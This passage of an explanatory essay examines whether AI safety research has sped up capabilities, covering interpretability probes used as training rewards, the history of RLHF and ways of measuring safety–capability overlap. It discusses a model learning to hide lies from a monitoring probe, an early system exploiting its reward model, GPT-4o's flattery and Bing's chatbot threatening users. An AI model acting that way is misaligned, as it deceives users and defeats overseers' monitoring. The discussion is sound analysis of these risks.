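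The finding solved a practical problem with long conversations. A program can save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, but the output of many models collapsed once the first token was dropped. In 2023, researchers at MIT, Meta and Carnegie Mellon traced the collapse to the missing sink. When they permanently kept the first few tokens along with the recent ones, the model could process a stream of text far longer than any it had trained on, though it still couldn't use the tokens dropped from the middle. OpenAI later built the idea into its gpt-oss open-weight models, released in August 2025, by giving each attention head a learned way to attend to nothing.

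This case is stronger than H3 in one respect, because a leading lab adopted the idea in a released model. But it is a much weaker example of safety research raising capabilities. Although the work counts as interpretability in the broad sense, the researchers were trying to make models run efficiently on long texts, not to make them safer.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, prefers the broad sense of "interpretability". In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he wrote that years of studying attention, including attention sinks, had brought "numerous fundamental improvements", and that this was interpretability work even when the analysis was informal. He also listed a 2013 image classifier, the H3 architecture, and the discovery of register tokens, which improved image models. He included work on how Transformers keep track of word order, which helped make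 today's very long inputs possible. These examples make a good case that understanding networks helps people improve them, but most of these advances would have happened even if nobody had worked on AI safety.

### Interpretability as a training signal

Since 2025, some researchers have used interpretability directly in training, instead of taking ideas from it for a new design. This is a large part of the work of the start-up Goodfire. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, compares today's models to software that nobody can debug. Ho wants tools that trace a fault to its cause, whether in the model or its training data, and allow precise repairs. He expects them to make AI more useful as well as safer. For a company with that aim, a better model is more an intended result than a side effect.

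Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the idea to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In reinforcement learning, a model generates various outputs, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Scoring an output is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but somebody has to check dozens of claims to score a long history essay. Goodfire's researchers reasoned that the model's activations might already indicate its uncertainty about each claim.

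They worked with Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by web search. The team then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's judgements. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When that estimate is high enough, Gemma has to reconsider the claim in a separate exchange and either keep it, withdraw it or correct it. The other two probes score the withdrawals and corrections. The reward combines these scores with checks that the text is readable and on topic.

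Scoring the first 300 steps of training this way cost about $3,800. The researchers estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that depended on the probes continuing to run while the model was in use:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
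- 35 points came from inserting corrections and withdrawals into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from repairing the false claims themselves.

To reach the 58% figure, the model also had to write 32 versions of each correction or withdrawal so that the probes could be used to select the best. The original Gemma, without reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when the probes flagged which claims to reconsider, so monitoring alone provided about half the benefit.

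Whether this made Gemma more capable depends on whether factual accuracy counts as a capability. The trained model scored within one point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and two points lower on the tenth, the general-knowledge test MMLU. It made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply become more cautious. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the system corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and handled 42% badly. Correcting a claim requires knowledge, which is a capability, while withdrawing one only requires the model to indicate that it may be wrong, which is closer to a safety property. By that count, Goodfire's method did more for honesty than for knowledge, though customers would pay for both. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the two could share mistakes, although the researchers audited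 samples by hand.

The same method could reward other behaviour that is hard to check. Prasad and colleagues suggest using it to reduce flattery and to shorten code and reasoning without making them worse. Shorter reasoning would directly lower the cost of running a model, so it would be a clearer capabilities gain than anything in the hallucination experiment.

Goodfire is also working on training data, and its *Research* page lists two projects from 2026. Xiao and Aranguri's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from April, deals with unwanted behaviour that arises in the later stages of training. Bergen and colleagues' *Predictive Data Debugging*, from June, is meant to reveal, before training starts, what a model will learn from a dataset. A developer who can find bad examples in advance avoids paying for a failed training run. This gain might never appear in a benchmark score, because the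 developer could have reached the same model on the second attempt.

Others have done similar work, including the Qwen Team, which has used autoencoder features in training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators described persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. They used these vectors to flag training examples likely to strengthen a bad trait. They also added the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during training. The model then no longer has to change its weights to produce the trait, so it shows less of it after the researchers stop adding the vector than it otherwise would. All these projects aimed to remove a fault, and the gain is mostly in reliability.

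### Does training on a probe spoil it?

Many safety researchers object to this use of interpretability for a reason unrelated to capabilities. Suppose a probe detects when a model is lying, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model may learn to stop lying, or it may learn to represent its lies in a way the probe doesn't detect, and training will favour either solution. In the second case, anyone relying on the probe for oversight would be worse off than before, because the model would still lie but the probe would no longer fire.

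Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed their method partly to address it. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. The model in training can therefore change those activations only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internals. Separate checks on readability make it harder to earn a reward with strange text that happens to set off the probe.

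The results are encouraging but limited. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that the model hadn't learned to evade them. The probes that detect false claims were not used in the reward. In tests on the trained model, 85–88% of the claims they flagged were false, but they missed around 40% of the false ones.

But the comparison of the reward probes used a single training run of only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues think the model might learn to evade the probes with longer training. Hallucination is also a fairly easy test, because a model that gets a date wrong usually has no incentive to hide the error. The frozen copy would offer less protection against a capable model that learned to write persuasive falsehoods, because the copy would read the same text and might also treat the falsehoods as true. A lab that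 wants to use interpretability for both purposes would benefit from keeping some probes out of training and checking whether their readings start to differ from the rest.

### The dispute over counterfactual contribution

People who know this record still disagree, largely on online forums, about how much interpretability has contributed to capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that transparency research, his term for this kind of work, had produced almost no spillover to capabilities. He asked for one major advance that it had decisively influenced. Another participant offered Hyena, provided it lived up to the paper's claims. Other researchers claim only that nobody has yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise.

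People who doubt that interpretability research has made models more capable can point to where the big improvements came from. The Transformer was designed largely to run more of a network's calculations in parallel. DeepMind's Chinchilla project made training more efficient by correcting an earlier estimate of how much text a model of a given size needs. Neither advance required knowing what a particular attention head does.

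Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks this way of counting misses the main effect. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has shaped how many people picture the inside of a neural network, and Habryka expects that this influenced many of their later decisions. He compared Olah's influence to that of a good linear algebra textbook, which has surely helped some people make discoveries, though hardly anyone could name one that came from it. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* describes a similar effect, in which understanding networks better suggests new ways to improve them. It recommends showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first.

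Habryka's argument is hard to test because it fits almost any evidence. If citations to interpretability are rare, a supporter can say the influence was too diffuse to cite. The argument also applies to every clear explanation of how neural networks work, whether or not the author cared about safety, so it doesn't show that interpretability has an unusually large effect. But these problems don't justify dismissing it, because labs publish little about how they improve their best models. An engineer who got an idea from an Anthropic paper would have no reason to say so in public, and often wouldn't be allowed to.

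A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* made a better argument for caution. They observed that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none had lasted as models grew. They added that so few proposed improvements of any kind survive that we learn little from each failure, while a single success could matter a great deal. Arithmetic supports this. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers have probably not made many more than ten serious attempts to turn safety-motivated interpretability into a better architecture.

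Another commenter complained that people defend the field by saying it has hardly helped capabilities, when it has hardly helped safety either. Potts, who is enthusiastic about interpretability, largely agrees that it has done little for safety. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. If interpretability has done little for either safety or capabilities, the absence of harm so far is a weak reason to support it as differential progress, and a method that finally worked might help both.

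On the published evidence, Hendrycks is closer to right about the size of the effect so far, though "almost none" is more accurate than "none". H3 is an example of safety research improving a capability, and its descendants are in use. But the gain was small compared with the gains from larger models and more data in the same years, and other people would probably have found it before long. The newer work on training is more concerning because it applies interpretability directly to models and does not depend on someone outside the field having a good idea.

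Better evidence is possible, and most of it would have to come from the labs:

- **Matched training runs.** A lab could train two large models with the same data and computing power, changing only the part that came from interpretability. The comparison between the H3 and GSS hybrids was a small version of this, and it cut the apparent contribution from three points to 0.2.
- **Decision records.** Labs keep notes on why they tried a change and whether it worked. An auditor could sample the successful changes and count how many began with an interpretability finding, which would capture influence that never reaches a citation.
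- **Staggered access.** A lab could give its interpretability tools to some of its training teams a few months before the others, then compare how quickly each team fixed faults and improved its models.
- **Reading lists.** Participants in the forum debate discussed betting on whether Olah's work would appear among the ten pieces that good machine-learning engineers most often recommend. A survey could settle that, but it would measure what engineers admire and not what improved their models.

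Matched runs would test Hendrycks's claim most directly, and decision records would test Habryka's. To learn how soon a rival would have had the same idea, an auditor would also need to know when other labs began similar work, which is among the information labs are least willing to share.

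## How did training on human feedback turn from safety research into a product technique?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has had a far larger commercial effect than anything interpretability has produced. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and old video games. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and its competitors trained their chatbots similarly. People still argue about how much difference the safety researchers made, because companies had their own reasons to want chatbots that do what customers ask.

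### How the method works

After its main training, a language model continues text and may not answer the question it is given. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on the problem, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page.

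People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. RLHF turns those choices into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 in three steps, and most later products followed this version. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Next, people compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

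The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that works much like chess ratings. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training makes this loss as small as possible on average:

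L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model scores one answer two points higher than another, which means it predicts that people will choose the first answer 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 if a person chooses the first answer and 2.13 if they choose the second, and training changes the scores much more in the second case.

In the last step, the language model trains to maximise the average value of

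r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave after the imitation step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. If an answer becomes ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 2.3β, and researchers choose β to set how much drift they will accept. They need some limit because the reward model has learned only from fairly ordinary answers. With no penalty, the language model may find strange ones that score well and that people would dislike.

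### Backflips and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human feedback to train systems on tasks that did not involve language. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. Reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, so a reward model fitted to a small sample of these choices scored the rest. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

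On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level. The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with the $25 they spent on computing.

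They also found an early case of a system exploiting its reward model. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, one system trained to play Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies could go on indefinitely. Gathering new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

Paul Christiano had been writing about training AI on human feedback since 2015 and saw it as a first step. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail with systems too advanced for people to judge. He hoped a working version would get them to study those failures.

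The 2017 paper had authors from both OpenAI and DeepMind, so the method was never exclusive to one lab. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. A third, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic.

### What InstructGPT gained

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for the new models. The imitation step used about 13,000 prompts. The reward model used 33,000, each with four to nine answers to rank. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare.

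The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction with examples, so good prompting could achieve part of the gain. They also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had been through only the imitation step.

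Training on human feedback took little computing. The largest InstructGPT model needed 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model, which was a commercial argument for alignment work.

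It is less clear that InstructGPT was more capable. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The model got worse on some academic tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. RLHF improved the model's abilities less than it improved how reliably the model did what people wanted, but customers pay for both.

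The safety results were mixed too. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and many more when asked to be toxic. It was also no less biased. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful. Much of the improvement was therefore in following instructions, which helps customers but also anyone who wants to misuse the model.

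### ChatGPT and its rivals

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The versions it sold were trained slightly differently from those in the InstructGPT paper. One of them, text-davinci-002, was trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating good answers, including some that people had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used the full method and appeared in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT.

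ChatGPT used the same method as InstructGPT with conversations added, according to OpenAI (2022). Trainers wrote both sides of a dialogue for the imitation step, then ranked alternative replies. The underlying model had finished its main training in early 2022, and Leike later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models that had been on the API for almost a year. Some of its faults came from the feedback, including its long-windedness, which was partly due to trainers preferring longer answers that looked more complete.

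OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to grow so quickly. In an office betting pool on first-week users, the highest guess was reportedly 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

Competitors could build on existing work. Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, and DeepMind followed in September with a chatbot called Sparrow. The one-month gap is poor evidence of how hard the method was to copy, because Anthropic employed people who had worked on it at OpenAI, including an InstructGPT co-author. Meta released Llama 2 with open weights in July 2023, along with a detailed account of its RLHF training, which used more than a million human comparisons. By then RLHF was ordinary practice. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay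 from spring 2023, said that all the labs were using RLHF or a variant to align their current models, but warned that it probably wouldn't work for superhuman systems because people could not reliably judge their outputs.

### Replacing the reward model and the people

Once RLHF was a production process, there was money in making it cheaper. One way was to do without the reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists three methods of this kind, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) became the best known. Researchers at Stanford derived it in 2023 from the two formulas above. For the model that best balances reward against drift, the reward of any answer equals β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels, leaving

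L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)))

With direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer can train a model on human comparisons of answers without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. Another method, KTO, doesn't need pairs of answers, only a judgement of whether each answer is good or bad.

The other expense was paying people to judge answers. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow a list of written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, an AI model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices train the reward model. In the original experiments, people still judged helpfulness while AI judged harmlessness. The method was also safety research, since people will need help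 to supervise systems that outperform them, and it removed the cost of paying people to judge harmlessness when making a commercial chatbot.

Since late 2024, labs have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked without relying on preferences, such as mathematics and programming. Human and AI judgements remain useful for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone and helpfulness. Training on these judgements can still go wrong. For example, OpenAI partly attributed GPT-4o's flattery to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

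RLHF may have made the newer training easier to start, because labs already had software and staff for reinforcement learning on language models. This could be its largest contribution to capabilities, though nobody seems to have measured it, and labs would have built the same software for mathematics even without RLHF.

### Christiano's defence

Eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that his work on RLHF had done more good than harm. He thought researchers would struggle to make progress on difficult alignment problems before solving the basic ones. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a model that learns from expensive human judgements. And a working system let researchers study failures they had previously only been able to argue about.

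He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other improvised fixes could deal with many obvious faults. In his view, somebody would certainly have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also doubted that holding it back would have been safer, because people would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up more abruptly. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

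Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He said no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He also complained that defenders of RLHF used to say the work would not happen without them.

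Christiano replied that he had always expected others to develop RLHF eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start sooner on whatever came next. But he said most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on models the size of GPT-3. He had underestimated, by a factor of about a hundred, how large models would need to be for debate and similar techniques to become interesting. This is a serious concession, because it means safety researchers could have waited for larger models and lost little. If RLHF was coming anyway, its early arrival added less to capabilities than the critics think, and also less to safety than Christiano had hoped.

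### The technical gain and the money

The 73% figure from InstructGPT is only limited evidence against the claim that imitation works nearly as well, because the full method used a large set of comparisons that the imitation model did not. OpenAI could have spent the money for those comparisons on more and better demonstrations. Christiano had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 that suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter had tried text-davinci-002 in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better.

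RLHF may matter more for preventing embarrassing answers than for improving typical ones. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Several people discussing the episode guessed that it had been trained without RLHF, and Habryka took it as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Others thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly. The chatbot could also search the web, which gave users another way to provoke it, so the episode is at most weak evidence that RLHF prevents such behavior.

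RLHF was evidently not enough to cause the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT, though it may have been necessary. In January 2023, Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* described a technology built "with billions from Microsoft", and the journalist Karen Hao has reported that Google's leaders refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. But Microsoft had made its first billion-dollar investment in 2019, before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, and models trained on human feedback were the default in OpenAI's API for ten months without starting a boom. ChatGPT added a free and simple chat window, which Christiano thought mattered much more than the choice between RLHF and imitation.

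Habryka estimated that ChatGPT caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first objected that if every important event were credited with an effect that large, the effects would add up to far more than the total investment. Their views moved closer once Habryka explained that he was assuming a total of $200–500 billion, which made his figure an increase of 2–5%. Christiano then estimated that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly into the most advanced systems and brought in less careful companies. Both estimates are for the whole product, so RLHF's share must be smaller.

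The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) objects more broadly in *ASI existential risk* that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media, and so helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway. He thinks it leaves out what markets don't supply, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading, and that others can reuse the same techniques to build less restricted models. His description of the incentives is convincing, but it also supports Christiano, because if the market would have paid for RLHF anyway, the researchers who developed it first are responsible for only a little of the acceleration.

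Some of these claims are much easier to test than others:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF gives better answers than imitation | Contractors preferred it about 73% of the time | Spend equal sums on demonstrations and comparisons for the same model |
| A chatbot without RLHF would not sell | Bing's troubles, with several other possible causes | Give randomly chosen users one of two versions and compare complaints and subscriptions |
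| ChatGPT increased investment in AI | Google's change of plan and the timing of new spending | Compare companies' internal budgets from before and after the launch |
| RLHF caused that increase | Ten months on the API without a boom suggest it was not enough by itself | None directly, since nobody can repeat the launch without it |
| RLHF brought dangerous AI closer by days or months | Personal estimates | None |

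The labs routinely compare versions of a chatbot before a release, so they could run the first two tests with little extra work and may already have done so. The best public figure is still OpenAI's 73%, which comes from contractors rating single answers in 2022, not from customers deciding whether to pay.

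## Can the overlap between safety and capabilities be measured?

People who argue about how much safety research has sped up AI mostly rely on personal estimates and a few well-documented cases. Dan Hendrycks, who thinks interpretability has contributed almost nothing to capabilities, has helped develop two ways of measuring the overlap. The first is for researchers to test their own safety methods for side effects on capabilities, and the second is to compare many models' scores on safety and capability tests. Other researchers have counted citations.

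### Reporting both effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call these side effects "capabilities externalities". They imagine a researcher who wants to improve on model A's safety score. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capabilities, while model C is better than A on both. They consider B the clearer improvement, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but is also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

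Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing any new safety method in two ways. The first test measures how much it improves the safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs. The second measures its effect on general capability, using a benchmark such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, so a method makes differential progress on safety only if it improves detection more than its effect on accuracy would predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected training on people's preferences to improve general capabilities substantially as well, because "users prefer smarter models".

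They describe the goal as a better "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio would depend on the units. Their paper recommends counting reliability in nines, so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Suppose one method raises reliability from 90% to 99%, another raises it from 99% to 99.9%, and each adds one point of ImageNet accuracy. The first method's ratio is ten times the second's if reliability is measured in percentage points, but the two ratios are equal if it is measured in nines.

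Comparing a method with the trend avoids this problem. If each extra point of capability normally comes with two points of safety, a method that adds one point of capability and seven of safety has gained five more points of safety than expected.

Some researchers object that they must advance capabilities to study the safety of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models. Christiano later admitted that techniques such as debate needed far larger models than he had expected, which gives their reply some support.

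### One completed questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term future.) Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Two require written answers, on why the work helps safety more than capabilities and how it might do harm. The other four are checkboxes, such as whether the work helps with general goals like efficiency or reasoning.

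In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) completed the sheet for a method of reading and changing a model's activations. They compared a model's activations when it was told to pretend to be honest with its activations when it was told to pretend to be dishonest, and used the difference to push the model towards honesty. Their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

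They wrote on the sheet that the work does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model "is fixed and has its behavior nudged". They suggested that the work could do harm if people came to worry less about AI systems that only pretend to share human goals, and developers or countries then raced harder. They left two boxes empty, one for abilities that general aptitude strongly predicts and one for safety gains that come from advancing capabilities. Their answer to the last question, which is about uncertainties in the work, mostly describes the work's importance.

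The answer about capabilities is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement, and it comes from people with an interest in a favourable result. Hendrycks was a co-author. A year later, he and several of the same researchers found that more capable models also tend to score higher on TruthfulQA. This finding doesn't refute the sheet, because Zou and colleagues compared a model with itself, but it makes the empty boxes harder to interpret.

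The sheets can still reveal effects that a paper might otherwise not mention. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled one in for *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text faster. The sheet lists this as a contribution to capabilities, but a small one, because other tools already gave similar speedups.

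A sheet filled in at publication cannot cover what other people later do with the research. The 2022 study of induction heads did not improve any model, so its sheet would have listed almost no externality, yet the study helped inspire H3 and Hyena.

### Correlating safety tests with capabilities

Hendrycks's second approach uses scores from models that already exist. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks (standard tests of safety) measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. Their title refers to presenting better capabilities as progress on safety. The method has four steps:

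1. Collect the scores of many models on several capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They analysed 27 base models, which have not had chat training, separately.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
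3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most between models. This sum is a model's capabilities score.
4. Arrange each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, then calculate its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 100% if the orders match, −100% if they are opposite, and around zero if they are unrelated.

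In symbols, if zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

capabilities scoreᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' capability scores and 78.3% of the variation in the base models'.

| Benchmark | What a higher safety score means | Correlation, chat models |
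|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Better replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence that better matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to tricks that get past refusals | −31.4% |
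| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with MMLU accuracy rather than with the capabilities score. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capabilities.

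Small choices in how to measure a property can change the result completely. Calibration means that a model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. It adds two terms together:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration, and lower scores are better. A model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24, while one that always says 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated. The RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, which is why its correlation is so much lower.

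### An example with four models

The same calculation is easy to follow with four invented models and two capability benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 30 | −1.70 | 35 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 58 | 30 | −0.85 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 62 | 50 | 0.85 | 45 | 75 | 40 |
| D | 74 | 50 | 1.70 | 70 | 55 | 50 |

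The average knowledge score is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, so A's standardised score is −1.4. In mathematics, the average is 40 and the standard deviation is again 10, so A's standardised score is −1. When there are only two benchmarks and they rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.707. A's capabilities score is therefore 0.707 × (−1.4 − 1) = −1.70. The component accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

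When no models tie, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. B and C swap places on truthfulness, so D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. The same formula gives 0% for resisting jailbreaks and −80% for avoiding flattery.

Now suppose every developer adopts a technique from a new safety paper, and each model gains ten points on truthfulness and, as a side effect, ten points on knowledge. This is a large capabilities externality, but the correlation is still 80%. The models keep the same order on truthfulness, and standardising removes any gain in knowledge that they all share. The method compares models with one another, so it cannot detect an advance that helps them all equally.

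### Why the correlations don't measure spillovers

A high correlation does not show that safety research made models more capable, or that greater capability made them safer. Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post by some of the same researchers, pointed out that later models are usually more capable and have also had more safety work, so safety and capability scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. One reader added that the correlation for WMDP could become positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. Speaking for himself, adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks.

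He described them as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models grow, a more reasonable use. If larger models become more truthful anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on flattery. But the prediction can fail if a benchmark misses the problem it is meant to measure, or if the correlation changes. According to the post, TruthfulQA's correlation seemed weaker among less capable models.

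A low correlation with capabilities is not evidence of quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that graded models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero. A benchmark with a negative correlation can also give high scores for ignorance. A model that knows no biology, for example, gets an excellent safety score on WMDP. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not have helped to design a weapon.

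Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. A benchmark alone would not be enough, because their method needs a safety score for each model, whereas interpretability produces tools and explanations. A tool can work well on an unsafe model. Researchers can measure a tool's direct side effects by using it to change a model and testing the model before and after, as Prasad and colleagues did in their work on hallucinations, but such tests cover only the researchers' own use of the tool.

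### Later studies

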